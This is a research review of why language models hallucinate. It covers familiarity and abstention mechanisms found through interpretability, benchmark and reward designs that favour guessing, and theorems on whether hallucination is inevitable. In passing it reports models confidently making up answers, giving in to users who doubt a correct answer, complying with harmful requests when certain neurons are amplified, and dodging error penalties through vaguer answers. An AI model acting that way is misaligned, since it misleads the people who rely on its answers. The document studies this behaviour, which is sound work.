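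The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were also about twice the size of the state, so the experiments show what the features can do at extreme strengths, which may differ from what they normally do.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Their features still controlled when the chat model declined, which suggests that post-training linked declining to a familiarity signal already present after pretraining.

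The same features affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. If this feature activates by mistake on a known name, it could therefore keep a stored fact from reaching the answer.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their main tool is the attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build one. Researchers train a substitute model that replaces the neurons of the feed-forward blocks with features that are easier to interpret, 30 million in this case. They then calculate how strongly each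 active feature raises or lowers the others and keep only the most important links.

Such a graph leaves out much of the computation. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graph takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

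One example uses the unknown name Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the graph for the chat question, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly to apologise. Features that respond to any chat-style prompt activate the "can't answer" group directly, so the model's default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default.

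When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified".

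Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, although the proposed mechanism suggested it would. Most interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer and known-entity features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, Claude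 declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

This suggests that some hallucinations may be failures of a familiarity check rather than of memory. A missing fact explains why Claude's answer about Karpathy was wrong, but Claude was apparently just as ignorant about Batson and abstained, the difference being that it recognised Karpathy's name. If this hypothesis is right, a model should be especially likely to make up facts about subjects it recognises but knows little about. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure how much self-knowledge the check involves, since the model may only be guessing from the name whether it is likely to have an answer.

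### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons linked to hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer. From these measurements, they trained a simple classifier to detect wrong answers, with a penalty that forced it to use few neurons. The "H-Neurons" are those whose activity made the classifier more likely to predict a hallucination.

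The table compares this classifier with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns cover questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | Accuracy on trivia, H-Neurons | Accuracy on trivia, random neurons | Accuracy on invented things, H-Neurons | Accuracy on invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
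| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

A tiny share of neurons carries much of the information needed to detect a wrong answer, although the method failed on invented things in Llama 3.1 8B.

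Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. With higher activity, the models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user doubted them, and complied with harmful requests. The researchers call this pattern over-compliance and suggest that hallucination is one form of it, in which the model supplies the answer the user seems to expect.

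The changes were moderate. Compliance rose by about 3.0 percentage points on average for each unit added to the factor in the three smaller models and by 2.4 in the three larger ones, though it sometimes fell at intermediate or high settings. The test with misleading passages is also a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that repeats a false claim from its prompt is faithful to its source.

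To find out when these neurons arise, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers to the six corresponding base models. The classifiers still detected hallucinations better than chance in all six, and in most models instruction tuning had changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most other neurons. This agrees with Ferrando's finding that pretraining already produces the signals.

Neurons that predict false answers don't necessarily cause them. They might respond to unfamiliar questions, which a model is more likely to get wrong. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model. They could again use the neurons to detect hallucinations, but switching the neurons off lowered accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia for Gemma and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions for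 MedGemma. Switching off random neurons in the same layers of Gemma gave 48.2%, so only about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop was specific to the chosen neurons. Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though, because the scoring counted abstentions as wrong. Turning false answers into abstentions would not have raised the score.

In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons that the classifier selected across three question sets correlated strongly with neurons it left out, and it selected no neuron for all three sets. The penalty makes the classifier pick one neuron from a group that behaves alike, so a short list of H-Neurons doesn't mean that only those neurons carry the signal.

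### Recognising a name without having the fact

Ferrando labeled a name as known only if the model could state facts about it, so the labels could not show how far recognition and knowledge differ. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) separated the two by testing the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a classifier on the network's state at the end of questions such as "Who is…?", before the model had written anything. In the largest model from each of four families, this classifier rated a randomly chosen real name as more familiar than an invented one 86 to 93% of the time. A classifier that used only the letters of the names did so 79% of the time, so spelling could explain part of the result.

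Qwen3-14B could recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. Its internal state distinguished real names from invented ones, but the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real names in the answer test.

Among real names, familiarity helped predict accuracy. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, a name the model described correctly had a higher familiarity score than one it described wrongly in 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The score still helped after Brzezinka controlled for Wikipedia page views. But familiarity with a name is at best a partial guide to whether the model has a particular fact, so a check that relied on it would let many wrong answers through.

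Networks may also carry signals closer to the answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity just before the answer separated correct from wrong answers 73% of the time. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that information is missing, such as a news report saying the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model answered every question in this test, so the signal did not lead it to abstain.

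### Questions without a name

Many questions that a model can't answer don't depend on a name. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a mix of answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

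Their measure compares the scores that the network gives to possible first tokens. Let $z_c$ be the highest score of any token that begins an answer, and $z_a$ the highest score of any token that begins an abstention. The margin is

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

If the margin $\Delta$ is positive, the network leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the networks distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent. But 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

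Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block added to the margin. About 5% of the components in a typical model strongly affected it. Components that favour answering were more common in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention were more common in later layers. For example, on one unanswerable question, the push towards abstention in Qwen 3.5 4B came too late and was too weak to reverse the margin.

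Strengthening the components that favour abstention, by up to three times, cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that favour answering made models answer more often, not less, so these components do not simply push models towards answering.

A separate classifier that read each component's contribution chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did. The networks therefore contained information about answerability that did not reach their output. This supports a broader version of the hypothesis, in which the failure lies in the decision to answer and a familiar name is only one possible cause. However, the evidence is about questions that could not be answered from the material given. Nguyen and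 colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Models that answer by default

Claude declines by default, but not every model does. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all about events after its training. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got two thirds of them wrong. Asked who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor.

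Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, so a recent date may have prompted Qwen to decline. Kazei also searched the model's features and found several linked to declining, including one for the typical opening "As of my knowledge cutoff". The search found none similarly linked to wrong answers. Kazei concluded that this model answers by default, whereas Claude and Gemma 2 decline by default, although the search covered only one autoencoder at one layer.

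Steering also had a more limited effect in Qwen. Pushing its state towards declining made nearly all of 30 wrong answers begin with words typical of an abstention, but only about 30% ended as abstentions, while the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its state, led to about the same share of abstentions. This direction therefore seems to control Qwen's opening words more than its decision to withhold an answer.

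Post-training may explain the difference between models. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Its developers had trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had confidently answered wrongly, and Kazei found no description of a similar step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues report that Gemma 2's developers included training examples that encourage the model to decline. The comparison involves few models, which also differ in many other ways.

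Similarly, in Brzezinka's tests, models from all four families had internal signals of familiarity, but only Gemma 4 declined any questions. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers and never abstained. Gemma 4 12B declined 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Brzezinka suggests that Gemma has learned to be cautious about biographies.

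Steering reproduced Ferrando's result in Gemma 4 12B. When steering made well-known athletes seem unfamiliar, the model declined 100% of questions, up from 24%. When it made unknown and invented athletes seem familiar, the model declined none, down from 73%, and wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random changes of the same size produced no abstentions and often made the text incoherent. Because the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, the experiment shows that a familiarity signal can control abstention, but not that the model normally uses the signal this way.

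Steering can also work through a more general tendency to decline. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. Adding any one of them also affected how often the model declined the other kinds of prompt, which suggests that the three share a common component. A feature that makes a model decline questions about famous people might therefore work partly through this component, without making the names seem unfamiliar. In Gemma 4 12B, at least, Brzezinka found that the directions for familiarity and for declining were nearly unrelated, and that the familiarity direction appeared in the middle layers, much earlier than the one for declining.

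A more direct test of the hypothesis would ask a model for facts it lacks and compare how often it abstains for famous and obscure subjects. The result would probably depend on whether the model answers or declines by default. Models that rarely decline, such as Qwen3-14B, answer even when their internal state marks a name as unfamiliar, so a false sense of familiarity can't be what stops them from abstaining.

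## Do benchmarks that reward guessing keep models from saying they do not know?

Many models have an internal signal that a question is unfamiliar but answer it anyway. Post-training could teach them to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits it doesn't know. The researchers made this argument in the preprint and added an experiment in the *Nature* version.

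### Why a guess never loses

Under right-or-wrong scoring, an abstention always earns 0 and at least one possible answer earns 1, so a model's most probable answer has an expected score above 0, however uncertain the model is. A model with no information about a person's birthday would earn an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing a date. Over 3,650 such questions, it would score about ten points more than a model that always abstains, but it would also make about 3,640 false statements.

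Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and SWE-bench, where a model's software patch either passes a set of tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, an abstention may score lower than a "fair" response that contains hallucinations.

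The argument also covers models that can search the web. When a search turns up nothing conclusive, the model is again better off guessing.

### Penalties and thresholds

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right should give it only if the expected score is above 0:

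$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, the penalty has to be $L = t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.)

| Chance that the best answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
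| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. Adding $L$ to every score and dividing by $1 + L$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. A penalty of $L = 3$ is therefore equivalent to giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know".

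Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers and told students the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same, which would make their rubrics open. They argue that when the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because a cautious model scores better if the penalty is high and a bolder one scores better if it is low. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses.

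### What accuracy leaves out

OpenAI's web page about the preprint compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The first three rows below are Kalai and colleagues' figures, and the last two are calculated from them using the penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
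| Score with penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scored 2 points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. On the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

The *Nature* article reports a larger experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to Horokh and Rizzo, the models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues also made a more cautious version of each model by adding a consistency check. The model answers the question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

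Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. If it samples two answers independently and says "I don't know" unless they agree, it answers only when both are right, which happens 36% of the time. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, this check lowers the expected score from 0.60 to 0.36. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the check raises the expected score from 0.20 to 0.36.

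The real results showed the same pattern. The check made all four models abstain more and hallucinate less, but they also gave fewer correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard the check. Under an open rubric, where the models were told that abstaining earned partial credit, all four abstained more often, and the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73.

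At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below 0, the score of a model that always abstains. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. If Gemini 3 Pro had answered every question and got 71% right, it would have scored 0.71 − 3 × 0.29 = −0.16.

This experiment shows that the scoring rule determines which version of a model looks better, but not that scoring rules caused the models to guess.

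### From test scores to training

A benchmark score does not change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's page that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks can influence a model only through its developers, who can choose among versions of the model by benchmark accuracy or train it with rewards that follow the same right-or-wrong rule.

Choosing between versions is the weaker route, because it can only favour differences that already exist between them. Developers also don't always choose the most accurate version. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA.

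Training has a stronger influence, and experiments have tested it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a refusal on a problem that has a solution always receives 0, and the one-line proof applies to every training problem.

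They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. They then tested the models on three kinds of question that have no answer:

- mathematical word problems that human annotators had labelled as unanswerable
- factual questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located
- competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, often by deleting a necessary condition

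In one problem of the last kind, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The starting number has been deleted from the problem, so many answers fit. After standard training, a model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates dropped in all four models, in some by more than 80%. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell gives the refusal rate after standard training, then after mixed training.

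| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The two runs differed only in the training mix and its rewards, so this is good evidence that a reward can remove or restore refusals, at least in the three larger models. The smallest model hardly changed.

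The mixed training lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most 5 points on four tests, but by 3 to 10 points on a fifth, which has only 40 problems. Part of this loss may come from faulty training data. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so the reward sometimes taught models to refuse problems they could have solved. In contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its other abilities.

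This evidence does not cover the case of the unknown birthday, however. Shi and colleagues' reward still gives 0 both for abstaining on an answerable problem and for getting it wrong. Under that reward, a model should expect to score better by abstaining than by guessing only if it thinks the question is more likely to be unanswerable than its guess is to be right. Everyone has a birthday, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday still does better by guessing. Nobody could answer the factual questions in the test, so the refusals there don't show whether the models had learned to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues' experiments with rewards are closer to the birthday case, because their unfamiliar questions did have answers.

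### Reasoning models

Shi and colleagues cite tests that OpenAI published in 2025, in which early reasoning models tended to hallucinate more than models without reasoning training. We might have expected fewer errors, because writing out intermediate steps helps a model recall facts and avoid snowballing mistakes. Training on solvable problems may explain the result, because it doesn't reward a model for stopping without an answer. One reasoning model, o4-mini, abstained on only 1% of SimpleQA questions.

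The later model in that comparison also reasons before it answers, and it abstained on 52% of the questions, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that always guesses. OpenAI's page doesn't explain what changed between the two models, so we can't tell from the comparison whether different rewards caused the difference in abstention.

### Human raters

Preference alignment can also reward guessing, even if raters dislike false answers. Suppose a rater prefers a right answer to "I don't know", and prefers "I don't know" to an answer they recognise as false. If the rater catches every false answer, they prefer a guess exactly when it is right. Training then favours guessing whenever the model is more than 50% confident, as would a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducts 1 for a wrong answer.

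Raters rarely catch everything. If they miss a share $u$ of false answers, a guess that is right with probability $p$ wins with probability $p + u(1-p)$, and it wins most comparisons when

$$p > \frac{0.5-u}{1-u}$$

A rater who misses 40% of false answers would favour even guesses that are only 17% likely to be right, and one who misses half would favour every guess.

How far this happens in practice depends on which answers raters can check. According to Kalai and colleagues, training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters have a fair chance of recognising those falsehoods, but they are unlikely to notice a wrong birthday for a stranger, and a plausible date looks more helpful to them than an admission of ignorance.

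### Objections to changing the scores

Users might not want a model that abstains often. One that declined half of their questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would be frustrating, and a company could lose customers to a competitor whose model answers more often. But most everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's, so a model would probably decline fewer of them. A model can also be honest without declining altogether, by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. If it knows only that a birthday is in autumn, it can say "sometime in autumn". However, a model could use vague answers to avoid the penalty for errors. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes models that learned to avoid hallucinations by including less information in their answers, which the researchers had to counteract.

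The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday may do no harm in casual use but could be harmful in a hospital that needs it to verify a patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match the harms of every use. They argue that stating a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, is still an improvement because it lets everyone grade by the same rule.

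A second difficulty is that a model has to estimate its own confidence, which can take a lot of computation. The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison for every question, and it misses errors that the model repeats, such as misconceptions learned from its training text. On OpenAI's page, Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can need much less computation to recognize its limits than to be accurate. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer. Some methods may also need less computation than the consistency check, such as Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, which needed no second answer but also made mistakes.

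Some tests already penalize wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few of them cannot outweigh the hundreds that don't, so they want to change the popular tests that reward guessing. That imbalance has since narrowed a little. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

### Results on a test with a penalty

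The best-known test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models answer without web access. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how large the penalty is. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

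By September 2026, the test was one of ten that Artificial Analysis used for its general ranking of models, according to its *AA-Omniscience* page. Developers who want to place well in that ranking now have some reason to discourage guessing in their models.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. The table gives this rate and the share of all questions answered wrong for six models. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) as it stood at the start of November 2026. This revised version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

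| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The 2025 results support the claim that accuracy alone is misleading. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy of the 36 models tested, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained, scoring 0, would have come fourth. Instructions to abstain when unsure had not been enough to stop most models from guessing too often.

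A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model's answers trustworthy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, it was wrong about 58% of the time, compared with 46% for Opus. Its rate was lower because it abstained so often on questions it could not answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

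The best models have improved, mostly by knowing more. On the original questions, the highest accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% for GPT-5.5 in an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, and to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The highest net score rose from 4.8 to 44, for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Fable 5.1 left only about 9% of the questions unanswered or partly answered, compared with 33% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. Wrong answers fell only from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1, so the hallucination rate rose from 49% to about 73%.

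That is a reasonable strategy under this scoring. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was right about 76% of the time when it gave a clearly right or wrong answer in the November results. Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time on the same measure, so it seems to apply a stricter standard. It led with a net score of 54, against 46 for Fable. With a penalty of 3, the same responses would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable about 2, although both models might answer differently if they knew of the higher penalty. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

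These figures are for hard questions without web access, so they are much higher than we would expect in everyday use. Developers' own tests give similar results for such questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model got 60.1% of the questions right on 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic test, and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong.

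Results for Anthropic's later models show that a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer does little to separate bold models from cautious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and these nearly cancel out, leaving its net score slightly lower but within the margin of error. With a penalty of 3, the more cautious Mythos 5 would have been clearly ahead.

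## Can hallucination be eliminated in principle?

Better scoring could lead developers to train models that abstain more often, but some researchers argue that no training could eliminate hallucination. Their proofs define hallucination differently and rest on different assumptions, and several do not rule out a model that avoids hallucinating by saying "I don't know".

### A truth designed to defeat every model

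The broadest claim comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to any question. A truth function gives the one correct answer to each question, and a model hallucinates if even one of its answers differs from the truth function's. Xu and colleagues ask whether one training procedure could produce a model with no wrong answers, whatever the truth function is.

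They prove that it could not by using diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof has four steps:

1. List every model in some family at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1 and so on. The family could include every language model in use today.
2. List every possible question in the same way.
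3. Write each model's answers in a row of a table.
4. Go down the diagonal and define the true answer to question $k$ as something other than model $k$'s answer.

In this small example, the true answer is the number on the diagonal plus one.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **7** | 4 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 7 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | **5** |
| Truth | 8 | 3 | 6 |

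The truth function is constructed so that each model $k$ answers question $k$ incorrectly. Training on true answers doesn't prevent this, because model $k$ has seen the answers to at most the first $k$ questions, and those answers are already fixed when the construction reaches question $k$. A program can also compute this truth function by running model $k$ on question $k$ and changing the answer.

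The result becomes stronger if the true answer to question $k$ differs from the answers of all models from 0 to $k$. Model $k$ is then wrong about question $k$ and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof by Xu and colleagues builds the truth function out of the models' own answers. It shows that every model fails under some truth function, but it doesn't show that the facts people ask about form such a function. If a program can compute a given truth function, that program is itself a model with no wrong answers under that function. The theorem therefore rules out a model that could learn any computable truth function from examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in real models "when used as general problem solvers", but a model can be useful without being a general problem solver.

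Their definition also covers much more than plausible false statements. One of their examples of a hallucination-prone task is listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n = 40$ the list has more than a trillion entries, so no current model could finish it. A model that stopped early or replied "I don't know" would count as hallucinating.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before answering one. But once it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong under some truth function, even if it is actually correct. For example, a calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 is wrong under a truth function that gives 12.

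The theorem also covers only models that learn about the truth from examples. Xu and colleagues write that it does not apply to a model that can consult a database or search engine, although they consider it an open question how well such tools scale.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

The theorem does not establish how often users would encounter an error. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after number 20 would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but users would ask one of them only about once in a million queries.

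Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this observation formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that, for any truth function and any distribution of questions, enough training data can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small. Xu's result holds in the same setting, so the two are compatible. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the training method rather than diagonalisation.

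The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. It returns the stored answer to a question it has seen and an empty reply to any other. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable, that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, and that there is an enormous amount of training data.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, far more than any corpus could cover. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about language, not even that similar questions have similar answers, and show that without such assumptions no method could do much better in the worst case. A model would need less data if there were patterns to learn from, but their theorem does not cover that case.

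Whether the memorising program hallucinates also depends on the definition. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination if it is not an acceptable answer. If a hallucination has to be a false statement, the program never hallucinates, however little data it has.

### Validity and breadth

A second group of theorems concerns whether a model can learn to write only valid text while still covering everything valid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied this as a game called language generation in the limit. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and any string outside it counts as a hallucination. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. After each one, the algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent has not shown. The algorithm wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

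Suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains every number from −1 up, the next contains every number from −2 up, and so on. Another candidate contains all whole numbers. An algorithm can win by always writing a number larger than any it has seen, because every candidate that contains a number also contains all larger ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm wins for every countable list of candidates, meaning a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

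But this strategy never writes a negative number. A model that only writes "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether an algorithm could eventually be able to produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones.

Full breadth is impossible in the number game. Suppose some algorithm could achieve it for every candidate. The opponent starts by showing −1, 0, 1 and so on until the algorithm's range is exactly the whole numbers from −1 up. Then the opponent adds −2 and continues until the range starts at −2, then adds −3, and so on. The opponent eventually shows every whole number, so the true language is all of them. But the algorithm's range was too small infinitely many times, which contradicts the assumption.

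Kalavasis and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly drawn examples. For most lists of candidate languages, any model in a large class, including those that predict the next token, must either hallucinate or leave out part of the language.

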